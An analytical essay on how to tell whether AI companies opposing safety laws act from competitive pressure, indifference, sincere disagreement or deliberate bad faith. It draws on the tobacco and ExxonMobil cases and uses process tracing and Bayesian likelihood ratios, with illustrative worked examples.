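Structural incentives can lead to deliberate opposition. For example, investors may favour a company that moves fast. Its board then appoints a leader who thinks the risk is small, and the leader hires lobbyists to stop a law that would require testing. The lobbyists campaign deliberately, but competition for money explains how the campaign began, so the resistance is both structural and deliberate.

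Incentives made it likely that somebody like Blake would run the company, but Blake still decided what to tell the lobbyists. If Blake told them to deny a danger that the company's own tests had revealed, pressure from investors would help explain the lie but wouldn't excuse it.

Intentions can also outlast the incentives that produced them. Suppose a treaty removes the competitive pressure by binding every rival. Avery would be relieved, but Blake would still consider the rule a waste of money, and the lobbyists would still have a budget, contacts in the legislature and a record of success to defend. A uniform rule helps companies that resist only because of competition, but it may not win over leaders who have been convinced by years of racing that there was never much danger.

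Deliberate opposition can in turn create structural incentives. If one company that gives no weight to losses from catastrophe defeats a uniform rule, every other company must keep racing, including those that wanted the rule. Their executives can then truthfully say that competition leaves them little choice, even though the competition continues because a rival defeated the rule.

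## How was deliberate opposition proved in tobacco and oil, and does AI match?

In August 2006 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the main American cigarette companies had deceived the public for about fifty years about a product they knew was deadly. Tobacco is the best-documented case of deliberate undermining, and writers on AI lobbying often invoke it. The tobacco companies' public conduct would not have been enough to prove the case against them, so we need to know what did prove it before we can judge whether AI companies resemble them in motive as well as tactics.

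### The cigarette makers' campaign

Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the early 1950s. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists several of the studies, including one from 1954 in which the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Scientists at the cigarette companies were following the same research. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed it for his employer and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

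That December, executives of several cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because they feared the government would act on the findings. According to Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, they decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the findings directly. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton then ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. The company presidents who signed it called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business", as quoted in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021).

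The companies also set up a research committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council could point to more than $130 million spent on independent research and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually controlled the grants. They rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping birds as pets. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had received the council's grants.

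The tobacco companies' private papers showed that they weren't acting on honest doubts. Their public conduct couldn't settle this, because a company with honest doubts could have done nearly all of the same things, such as paying for more research and telling the public that the question was still open. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1969 an executive at the same company wrote that "doubt is our product", because it was the best means of competing with the facts in the public's mind. Yet in 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive.

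The companies also accepted a weak safety measure to avoid stronger ones. From 1966, federal law required each cigarette pack to carry a one-line warning that smoking may be hazardous. Bommasani and colleagues write that the companies lobbied for this line in place of a fuller warning, and fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on packs. The weaker federal rules then overrode the states' efforts. A company can therefore support a safety law while deliberately undermining safety regulation.

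### How the proof came out

For forty years outsiders saw little more than the public side of the campaign. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had copied and smuggled out thousands of pages. In 1996 Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, said on *60 Minutes* that he believed its chief executive had lied to Congress about nicotine.

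Lawsuits produced far more documents. Minnesota sued the tobacco industry in 1994 and obtained tens of millions of pages through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over internal documents. The companies claimed that legal privilege protected many of the most damaging ones, but the court ordered them to release thousands of these, partly because a client can't use privilege to conceal a fraud. Liggett, one of the smaller manufacturers, broke with the other companies in 1997, admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, and gave documents to the states. The 1998 settlements required the companies to make their documents public.

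The US Justice Department sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under RICO, a racketeering law that Congress wrote to fight organised crime but which also allows civil suits. The department had to prove that the companies ran a joint enterprise and repeatedly used it to commit fraud. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, so executives who sincerely doubted that smoking was dangerous would have had a defence.

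Judge Gladys Kessler rejected that defence after a nine-month trial, in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. She found that the companies had long known that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive, but had publicly denied both. She wrote that they sold cigarettes "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success". She also found that they had a "gentleman's agreement" not to study the health effects of smoking in their own laboratories, which comes close to wilful blindness.

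On appeal, the companies objected that Kessler had inferred their intent by combining what different employees knew. The appeals judges doubted that method but upheld most of her ruling in 2009, because the evidence allowed her to infer that individual executives had made or approved statements they knew to be false or misleading. Their decision therefore did not depend on attributing to a company a belief that no single person in it held.

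### Exxon's forecasts

Exxon is a closer comparison than the cigarette companies for arguments about catastrophic AI risk. Its scientists were forecasting a harm that had hardly begun, whereas cigarettes were already killing people when the companies denied the harm.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, compared all the known temperature projections that the company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average, the scientists expected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. On a scale where 100% is a perfect forecast, their projections averaged 72%, while the forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a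 coming ice age and predicted that human-caused warming would first be detectable in about 2000.

ExxonMobil expressed far more doubt about climate change to the general public than in its internal documents and scientific papers. In a 2017 study, Supran and Oreskes found that 80% of the internal documents they analysed and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12% of the company's "advertorials", paid newspaper pieces that look like editorials, did the same, and 81% expressed doubt. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, drafted a plan for a campaign that would achieve victory when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science". The group included an Exxon lobbyist.

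This evidence is strong on what the company's scientists knew and weaker on what its executives believed. An executive could have read an accurate forecast and thought it too uncertain to act on, since nobody could check it until decades later. The company also published some of its climate research in journals, so it didn't hide everything it knew. ExxonMobil disputes the charge that it misled the public. It won a 2019 trial brought by New York's attorney general, but that case concerned what it had told investors about the cost of future climate rules, not whether it had deceived the public about the science.

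### What the evidence had to rule out

In both industries, the case for deliberate undermining combines evidence of private knowledge, public claims that contradicted it, and a coordinated plan. Any one of these alone could have another explanation.

| Evidence | What it helps to rule out | What could still explain it on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge of the danger | Sincere disagreement about the danger | A competitive trap, in which the company knows the risk but can't afford to act alone |
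| Public claims that contradict that knowledge | An honest public debate about the risk | Spokespeople who never heard what the scientists had found |
| A coordinated plan | Separate companies reacting to the same cost | Ordinary lobbying for a view that its backers hold sincerely |

The plan is also evidence against the idea that competition forced cigarette makers to act as they did. If they had feared losing customers to less scrupulous rivals, they could have used their joint meetings to ask for a strong warning on every pack. Instead, they used them to coordinate a denial.

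Proof took decades in both industries. The first large leak of tobacco documents came a little over forty years after the Plaza Hotel meeting, and Kessler's judgment came more than fifty years after it. Journalists published many of Exxon's early internal documents in 2015, almost four decades after the first projections. Supran and his co-authors also needed those decades of temperature records to show that the projections were accurate.

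Major fights over safety laws for advanced AI began only around 2023. Three years after the tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel, outsiders had none of the papers later used to prove the case against those companies in court. If AI companies were running a similar campaign, we should not expect to have similar papers yet, so their absence is only weak evidence that no such campaign exists.

AI companies may also leave fewer internal documents about the dangers of their products. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote published legal guidance that warns companies about employees who describe dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer can use the emails in court. They argue that companies will tend to avoid documenting dangers unless the law requires it. If so, a lack of incriminating documents could reflect legal advice as well as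 innocence. However, lawsuits and former employees have already revealed some internal documents from AI companies.

### Similar tactics

Researchers who compare AI with tobacco and oil mostly study what companies do in public, because that is what they can observe. Birhane and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture, drawn partly from earlier research on the tobacco, oil and drug industries. They found 249 instances, which shows that categories built for those industries also fit AI, but part of the resemblance comes from using those categories to search.

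The counts also depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. Birhane and colleagues call their work "primarily descriptive and interpretive" and don't try to measure how much capture occurs.

Many of the instances also have little to do with safety measures. Apart from those about public messaging, the most common instances involved companies breaking or stretching the law, mainly antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be acting badly, but we can't infer from that whether it would try to defeat a rule on testing for dangerous capabilities.

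News reports are also a poor guide to what a company believes. In two cases about copyright and privacy, both annotators recorded that a company had disregarded the law, but only one also recorded that it had misinterpreted the law, because the company publicly insisted it had done nothing illegal. Whether the company believed its own defence would matter a great deal to a judge in a fraud case, but readers can't tell from a news report. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles, and sincere opponents of a law would use it as readily as cynical ones.

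The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had a closer view of policymaking because they included current and former congressional staff. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that industry exerts influence through agenda-setting, which means influencing which issues policymakers consider. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control over the information that reaches officials in 9. Some mentioned efforts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the amount of computing power at which its stricter rules apply.

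These numbers count interviews in which a channel came up, and the interviewer had shown the experts a list of channels first. The researchers also didn't contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The experts attributed mostly commercial motives to companies: looking good, maximising profit, keeping the regulatory burden low or having predictable rules. The interviews are good evidence that companies try to influence policy through many channels, but they contain nothing comparable to Yeaman's note.

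### Money for research

Tobacco companies paid scientists to create doubt, and Abdalla and Abdalla asked whether technology companies could influence academics in a similar way. They examined the published CVs of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Of the professors whose funding sources they could establish, 52% had received money directly from large technology companies. Among those who had also written at least one paper on AI ethics, 58% (19 of 33) had received such money. That share rose to 97% when past employment and support during graduate study were included.

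Ethics researchers were no more likely to have received direct company money than AI researchers in general. In the same data, 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding had received it, which is also 58%. We would expect this if companies were funding AI research of all kinds, so the 58% among ethics researchers doesn't show that companies were buying influence over their critics, though it doesn't rule that out. The study also predates ChatGPT and concerns ethics and fairness more than catastrophic risk.

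Abdalla and Abdalla write that we can see the tobacco companies' intentions only because litigation revealed them, and they don't claim that technology companies are trying to influence academia. They offer a structural explanation, in which funding distorts research whatever the funder intends, because professors who need grants have a reason to choose questions that funders like. Their closest parallel to the tobacco papers comes from leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research on certain topics.

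### When is a demand for evidence a delaying tactic?

Asking for more research helped the cigarette companies because it sounded reasonable. Casper and colleagues argue that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can have the same effect. They ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations: a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper by Fred Singer that opposed action on climate change, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticised a California AI safety bill. The quotations are hard to tell apart, and all three say that the evidence doesn't yet justify action.

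But an honest scientist would use similar words about a weak case, so you can't tell from the wording whether a speaker is sincere. The evidence also differed, since by 1965 the US Surgeon General had formally linked smoking to lung cancer, whereas in 2024 nobody had observed a catastrophe caused by AI. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as one group.

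They also provide a way to tell whether people who ask for more evidence are sincere. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI systems, such as a ban on releasing a certain kind of model, from rules about how developers work, such as a requirement to assess risks and report incidents. Uncertainty can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a poor reason to delay a reporting requirement, because reports would reduce the uncertainty. Someone who really wants better evidence should therefore support rules that produce it, provided they are cheap.

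Casper and colleagues are particularly critical of a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, because five of its seventeen authors hadn't disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several start-ups. But some of the authors' later work suggests they were sincere. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author, was also a lead writer of the California report, and Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, two of the five with company ties, helped to lead or advise it. The report recommends disclosure requirements, outside assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm. It also argues that policymakers needn't wait until harm is observed, because some harms, such as those of a nuclear explosion, can be predicted without seeing them happen.

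This doesn't clear companies that ask for evidence and then fight reporting rules. S.J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco and helped run its campaign of delay, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". He was right about his own industry, but a demand for proof isn't always a way to delay.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compared the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US regulations and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is the opposite of what we might expect if AI companies were copying the tobacco strategy closely and also filling the official record with favourable research.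 On tobacco, by contrast, Tran and colleagues cite earlier work in which opponents of federal rules relied more than supporters did on sources that were not peer-reviewed or that had conflicts of interest.

The result covers only public written comments. Companies also have private meetings, lobbyists and their own published research, so they may have little need to persuade regulators through public comments. Tran and colleagues therefore conclude only that they found little support for the idea that companies can overwhelm regulators with information through comments alone. Still, the one part of the tobacco analogy that their study tested doesn't fit the data.

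### Safety work as a defence against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety work to hold off regulation. They distinguish two ways a company can use technology to reduce its legal burden. It can avoid an existing law, as developers of file-sharing networks did when they designed their software to escape copyright rules, or it can influence future law. Yew and Judge put tests of AI models in the second group because a company that designs and runs the tests becomes the technical authority on safety and can then argue for voluntary standards.

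One argument is that AI companies' testing serves much the same purpose as the Council for Tobacco Research, since it shows that somebody responsible is working on the problem and that legislators can wait. The first example comes from the dispute over the California bill. In 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the immaturity of AI testing "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had also told the US government that methods for evaluating risk were still in their infancy, and suggested that it should help to develop them.

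The comparison shows how a company benefits but not why it acted. Yew and Judge discuss encryption in similar terms. When a company encrypts messages so that even it can't read them, it protects its users and also saves itself the cost of answering government demands for those messages. Both effects are real, but they don't show which one the company wanted. Yew and Judge don't claim that the technologies fail to protect people, and they write about "framing" rather than pretext because, they say, a charge of pretext can depend on intentions.

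The theory of deliberate opposition would be impossible to refute if neglecting safety testing counted as recklessness and investing in it counted as an attempt to escape regulation. The tobacco case provides a better standard. The tobacco council was discredited because its lawyers refused to fund research that might have confirmed the danger of smoking. AI developers, by contrast, have published test results that embarrass them. An AI company's safety research would be comparable to the council's if the company's lawyers had stopped researchers from investigating the most serious risks.

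### Companies that warn about their own product

The biggest difference between the industries is that tobacco executives denied their product was dangerous, while several AI company leaders say theirs could kill everyone. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No cigarette company published anything comparable in the 1950s. Bommasani and colleagues draw historical lessons from tobacco and oil, but they say they are not suggesting that AI companies share those industries' motives, and they note that many AI companies have called for transparency.

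The usual contradiction between private knowledge and public denial is missing for these leaders. A document showing that Amodei privately considers AI dangerous would not prove deliberate undermining, because he says so in public. Proof would require a narrower contradiction, such as an executive telling legislators that a testing rule is useless after the company's own staff said it would catch a serious problem, or assuring the public that a model is safe after seeing test results that show otherwise.

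The difference doesn't extend to the whole industry. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote that discussion of AI's added risks was still largely based on "research questions and hypotheticals". The tobacco pattern could apply in its original form to people like him, but showing this would require evidence that they privately believe something else.

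Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the warnings are themselves a tactic. He argues that executives talk about extinction to draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to suggest that only they can control what they are building. In support, he points to a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Elon Musk and some other executives signed it, but none of them paused. He also notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised the companies' voluntary rules moments later, and within months pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

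The warnings began years before regulation threatened AI companies, which suggests that the companies didn't invent them to fend it off. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was publicly discussing the risk of human extinction from AI in 2011. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The European Commission didn't propose the AI Act until April 2021. Many of the people who gave the warnings in 2023, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also had no AI company to protect.

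Warnings about existential risk also do not seem to have distracted people from AI's present harms, at least among the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes but remained just as worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. Legislators have less time than survey participants and might respond differently, so von der Leyen's speech is still some evidence for Kayser-Bril's claim.

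The warnings have also been a poor way to avoid regulation. The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act had no specific duties for developers of general-purpose models, but the final law requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce systemic risks. ChatGPT's success probably did more than talk of extinction to cause that change. But unlike cigarette companies, AI companies have also fought legislation that their own executives' warnings helped inspire. California legislators wrote bills about catastrophic harm, and several AI companies then spent money opposing them.

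The failure to pause is harder to interpret. It could reflect insincerity, since Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, in the same year he signed the letter. It could also reflect a competitive trap, since the letter asked every laboratory to stop together and most of the leading ones hadn't signed. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, did not sign, so they broke no promise by continuing.

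Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and used it than that they agreed on it in a secret meeting. The objections don't rule out this weaker claim, because someone can use a warning opportunistically while believing it. An executive who sincerely fears extinction may also find that saying so impresses investors, wins meetings with heads of government and makes a rule about biased hiring software seem trivial. The Frank Statement shows that a company can profess great concern for the public while working against it. But private papers showed that the cigarette makers' promise was false, and Kayser-Bril cites no such papers for the AI executives' warnings.

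## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

Historians and political scientists often have to explain a single event, such as the outbreak of a war, without an experiment or a large set of similar cases. Many of them use process tracing, which means listing the possible explanations, working out what traces each would have left in the events leading up to the outcome, and looking for those traces. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story in which the explanations are the suspects. When an AI company fights a safety law, the four motives to test are a competitive trap, indifference, sincere disagreement and deliberate undermining.

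### Four kinds of test

In *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera judges a prediction by whether it is certain and whether it is unique. A prediction is certain if it must be true whenever the explanation is, and unique if no other known explanation makes it. Having or lacking each quality gives four kinds of test, which the table applies to a claim that a company deliberately undermined a testing law.

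| Test | Prediction | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Neither certain nor unique | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | The company hired more lobbyists when the bill appeared |
| Hoop | Certain but not unique | Still possible | Ruled out | The people who directed the campaign knew what the law would require |
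| Smoking gun | Unique but not certain | Strongly supported | Slightly less plausible | The campaign's director wrote that the tests would save lives and told staff to deny it |
| Doubly decisive | Certain and unique | Confirmed, with the rival explanations ruled out | Ruled out | In a full recording of the meeting where leaders chose to fight the law, they agree that it would work and plan to deny it |

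Van Evera writes that most predictions in social science are straws in the wind. Doubly decisive tests are rare, but Collier explains that researchers can sometimes get the same result by combining weaker tests. In the Holmes story, a racehorse trainer dies from a blow to the head. The obvious suspect, a prowler, is ruled out because only a member of the trainer's household could have drugged the stable boy that night. The trainer is ruled out because he couldn't have struck himself so hard. That leaves the horse, although most of the direct evidence against it is straws in the wind.

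This kind of elimination works only if it covers every possible explanation. If a company opposes a rule that binds all its rivals, a critic may rule out the competitive trap but can't then conclude that the company acted in bad faith, because indifference or sincere disagreement could also explain its opposition.

A clue can also be strong or weak depending on what else we know. The dead trainer was carrying a surgical knife. Collier treats it as a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if such knives are exceptionally unusual, and as a straw in the wind if they are only somewhat unusual. An internal email describing a safety bill as "an existential threat to the business" would be informative if the company rarely used such language, but would add very little if its lobbyists described every bill that way.

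### Likelihood ratios

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, think researchers don't need the four named tests, because evidence varies in strength by degree. They use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The main quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true divided by its probability if another is true. If a company would send a certain letter 60% of the time with one motive and 20% of the time with another, the letter has a likelihood ratio of 3. The rule is then

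odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations (a likelihood ratio of 1) doesn't change their relative odds, however damning it sounds. Evidence can fit one explanation and still count against it if it fits a rival better.

Fairfield and Charman advise researchers to estimate the ratio by imagining that each explanation is true in turn and asking how surprising the evidence would be. They apply this to a 2005 reform in Chile, when the right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that mainly helped the rich. Fairfield argued that the opposition accepted the change because the president had linked the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign and publicly challenged them to support the reform. One rival explanation was that Chile's political institutions encourage consensus. Another was that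 the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005, because they held fewer assets that qualified for the subsidy.

Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had considered ending the subsidy in several earlier reforms and had given up each time because the right resisted. Chile's institutions hadn't changed in the meantime, so the two researchers judged this testimony about 1,000 times more probable under Fairfield's explanation than under the institutional explanation. They judged it only about twice as probable under Fairfield's explanation as under the explanation about wealthy supporters.

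For this reason, they warn against comparing an explanation with its simple negation. "The company was not deliberately undermining the law" covers three very different motives, and we can't say how surprising a piece of evidence would be until we specify which motive we mean.

Fairfield and Charman express likelihood ratios in decibels, the scale used for sound, so a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, the difference between a quiet bedroom and a conversation, as decisive. By this standard, people often overrate evidence. The political scientist Andrew Bennett illustrated a smoking gun with evidence that had a probability of 0.2 if the hypothesis was true and 0.05 if it was false. Fairfield and Charman point out that this is only 6 decibels.

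### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose we first give each of the four motives a 25% chance, and then learn that a company has opposed a cheap safety rule that binds all its rivals.

We put the probability that a trapped company opposes such a rule at 0.2. It should normally welcome the rule, as the two-firm game showed, but it might doubt that its rivals would obey. An indifferent company has little reason to fight a cheap rule, so we give it 0.4. We go no higher than 0.6 for a company that sincerely thinks the rule is useless, because it might not bother to fight, and no higher than 0.8 for an underminer, because it might leave the fighting to others.

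We multiply each starting probability by the probability of opposition, which gives 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Dividing each by their total, 0.50, gives 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Deliberate undermining is now the most likely single motive, but still less likely than not.

Suppose documents then come to light in which the company's leaders appear to accept privately that the rule would reduce serious risk, while denying it in public. If the probability of finding such documents is 0.05 if the company is trapped or indifferent, 0.01 if it is a sincere opponent and 0.4 if it is an underminer, the same calculation raises the probability that it is an underminer to about 90%.

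| Motive | Starting probability | Chance of opposing the rule | Probability after the opposition | Chance of such documents | Probability after the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive trap | 25% | 0.2 | 10% | 0.05 | 2.8% |
| Indifference | 25% | 0.4 | 20% | 0.05 | 5.6% |
| Sincere disagreement | 25% | 0.6 | 30% | 0.01 | 1.7% |
| Deliberate undermining | 25% | 0.8 | 40% | 0.4 | 89.9% |

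The other three motives keep small probabilities because researchers could be mistaken about what the evidence shows. Leaders who knowingly mislead the public are underminers by definition, but Fairfield and Charman advise researchers to treat "a source stated X" as the evidence, and not X itself. An executive's email might have summarised the safety team's opinion, and a reader might mistake it for the executive's own. The executive might also have had no say in the lobbying, or might have changed their mind before speaking in public.

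The documents provide most of the evidence, especially for separating undermining from sincere disagreement. The company's opposition is only 1.3 times as likely under undermining as under sincere disagreement, whereas the documents are 40 times as likely. Together, the opposition and the documents favour undermining over sincere disagreement by 17 decibels, over the trap by 15 and over indifference by 12. None of these comes close to 30 decibels, so the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

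| Assumption changed | Final probability of deliberate undermining |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Undermining starts at 5%, and the other motives share the rest equally | 58% |
| Undermining starts at 1%, and the other motives share the rest equally | 21% |
| The chance of finding such documents at an underminer is 0.1 instead of 0.4 | 69% |
| The chance of finding them at a trapped or indifferent company is 0.2 instead of 0.05 | 72% |

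Someone who starts with a 1% suspicion of undermining would raise it to 44% after reading the documents, and so would still think indifference more likely. This person could agree with a more suspicious reader about what every page meant and still reach a different conclusion. Fairfield and Charman therefore suggest repeating the calculation with several starting points, or reporting only the likelihood ratios so that readers can supply their own.

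They also acknowledge the method's limits. Political researchers have no procedure for turning a document into a precise probability, and figures may only make vague judgments look exact. When the evidence is mixed, small changes in the figures can reverse the conclusion. Their full analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered that case and three others.

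Zaks (2020) is more critical, objecting in *Updating Bayesian(s)* that advocates of the Bayesian version give researchers too little guidance and don't acknowledge its pitfalls. A reply, *Understanding Bayesianism*, defends a much more positive view of what the method can do. The best case for it may be a remark by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys, reported by Bennett (2022) in *A Seminal Achievement*, that researchers had to make these judgments anyway and the Bayesian method makes them more transparent and reliable. In an argument about motives, the method can at least show whether two people disagree about the documents or started with different levels of suspicion.

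### Six tests for AI companies

Six tests could help distinguish the motives, including how a company reacts to a uniform rule. For each test, the table lists the result expected under each motive and the main confounder, another factor that could produce the same result.

| Test | Competitive trap | Indifference | Sincere disagreement | Deliberate undermining | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
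| How does the company react to a rule that binds all its rivals? | Supports it | Opposes it if complying costs more than fighting | Opposes it if it thinks the rule useless or harmful | Opposes it | Doubts about enforcement, especially against foreign rivals |
| How does it react to a nearly costless measure, such as disclosure? | Accepts it, even alone | Accepts or ignores it | Accepts it if it would produce useful evidence | Opposes it if it would expose a danger | Hidden costs, such as lawsuits or lost trade secrets |
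| Does its opposition follow a measure's cost or its safety content? | Follows how far the measure would set it back against rivals | Follows cost | Follows its own view of whether the measure works | Grows with the measure's power to reveal or restrict danger | Effective measures often cost more |
| What happens when incentives change? | It stops resisting once its rivals are bound | It stops once resisting costs more than complying | It continues until evidence changes its mind | It continues, perhaps by less visible means | Leaders, technology or public opinion change at the same time |
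| Do companies under similar pressure behave differently? | Very little | Very little | Yes, according to what their leaders believed beforehand | Yes, according to what their leaders are willing to do | The pressures are rarely as similar as they look |
| Does the company conceal things, or say one thing privately and another publicly? | No, since it gains by explaining the trap | Leaders rarely discuss safety at all | No, its private doubts match its public ones | Yes | Ordinary secrecy, or disagreement among staff |

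Measures that place almost no burden on companies are useful tests because they remove the most common excuse for resistance. A trapped company can publish its test results without falling behind, unless they reveal something its rivals could use. Sincere opponents who say that the evidence of danger is too thin have a reason to support disclosure, as Casper and colleagues argue. But disclosure usually carries more risk than it appears to. A published test result could become evidence in a lawsuit, and a company might fight a harmless reporting rule because it expects a legislature to follow it with a stricter one. Underminers can also accept weak disclosure to prevent stronger rules, as the cigarette makers did with their one-line warning.

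To find out whether a company is resisting a measure's cost or its effect on safety, we need to compare its responses to measures that differ in only one of the two. Suppose a bill has two provisions that would each cost a company $1 million a year. One requires it to publish a general statement of its safety principles, and the other allows outside testers to report dangerous results directly to a regulator. A company that cared only about cost would fight both equally hard. If it accepted the first and spent heavily to remove the second, it would be reacting to what the testers might find. It might still be acting in good faith if it believed the testers would raise false alarms, so we would also want to know whether it had proposed a way to check their results or had only asked legislators to delete the provision.

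When a company's incentives change, researchers can compare its behaviour before and after. Suppose a large state passes a testing law, the company rebuilds its procedures to comply, and a second state then proposes the same testing requirements. Complying with the second law would cost the company very little more. Neither a trapped company nor an indifferent one would have much reason to fight it, so if the company fought hard, that would be evidence of sincere disagreement or undermining. The evidence would be weaker if the second law carried heavier penalties or allowed private citizens to sue.

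Comparing companies is a better test of structural incentives than of honesty. If two companies with similar costs, investors and rivals take opposite sides on the same bill, competition alone can't explain why one of them resists it. Its leaders must have made a choice that others in their position didn't, though they may have made it honestly. One clue to their honesty is whether they held the same view of the risk before they had money at stake.

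Only evidence of concealment, or of a gap between private belief and public claims, can clearly separate a sincere opponent from an underminer who behaves like one in public. Looking for such evidence can still miss a company that practised wilful blindness. If executives cancelled a test because they suspected what it would find, their files would contain no result for them to deny. An investigator would have to look for records of the cancelled test and any discussion of why they cancelled it.

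### What weakens the inference

Some historians argue that American leaders plotted the Spanish-American War of 1898 to seize the Philippines. Others object that the leaders' diaries, private letters and official files never mention a plot. The first group replies that good conspirators don't leave records. The same argument arises whenever critics accuse a company of secret bad faith. Settling it means asking how likely investigators would have been to find a record if there had been a plot.

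In the worked example, the probability of undermining was 40% before anyone saw the company's files. If outsiders have to rely on leaks, which would expose an underminer only 2% of the time, the absence of a leak lowers that probability only to 39.5%. If a lawsuit has reached discovery, and the search would find incriminating documents at an underminer 90% of the time, finding none lowers it to about 6%. The absence of incriminating documents is therefore weak evidence of innocence before discovery but can be strong evidence after it.

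If finding documents would raise the probability of undermining, then failing to find them must lower it, if only slightly. It would therefore be a mistake to treat documents that turn up as proof but missing ones as neutral or even suspicious. Van Evera makes the related point that nobody can test a theory that fits every possible observation.

Opposition is also harder to interpret when a bill is badly drafted. The example assumed a cheap and sensible rule, but a real bill may be vague, duplicate existing law or require tests that don't work, and companies may oppose it whatever their motive. Suppose the probability of opposing a badly drafted bill is 0.6 for a trapped company, 0.7 for an indifferent one, and 0.9 for both a sincere opponent and an underminer. Opposition then raises the probability that a company is an underminer from 25% to only 29%, instead of the 40% in the example.

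The amendments a company requests can help tell the explanations apart. If its objection is to a vague definition, we would expect it to propose a clearer one and stop fighting when legislators adopt it. If it raises a new objection each time legislators resolve the last one, the drafting probably wasn't the problem. But an amendment can also remove a bill's substance while appearing to tidy its wording, so somebody has to judge what each proposed change would do.

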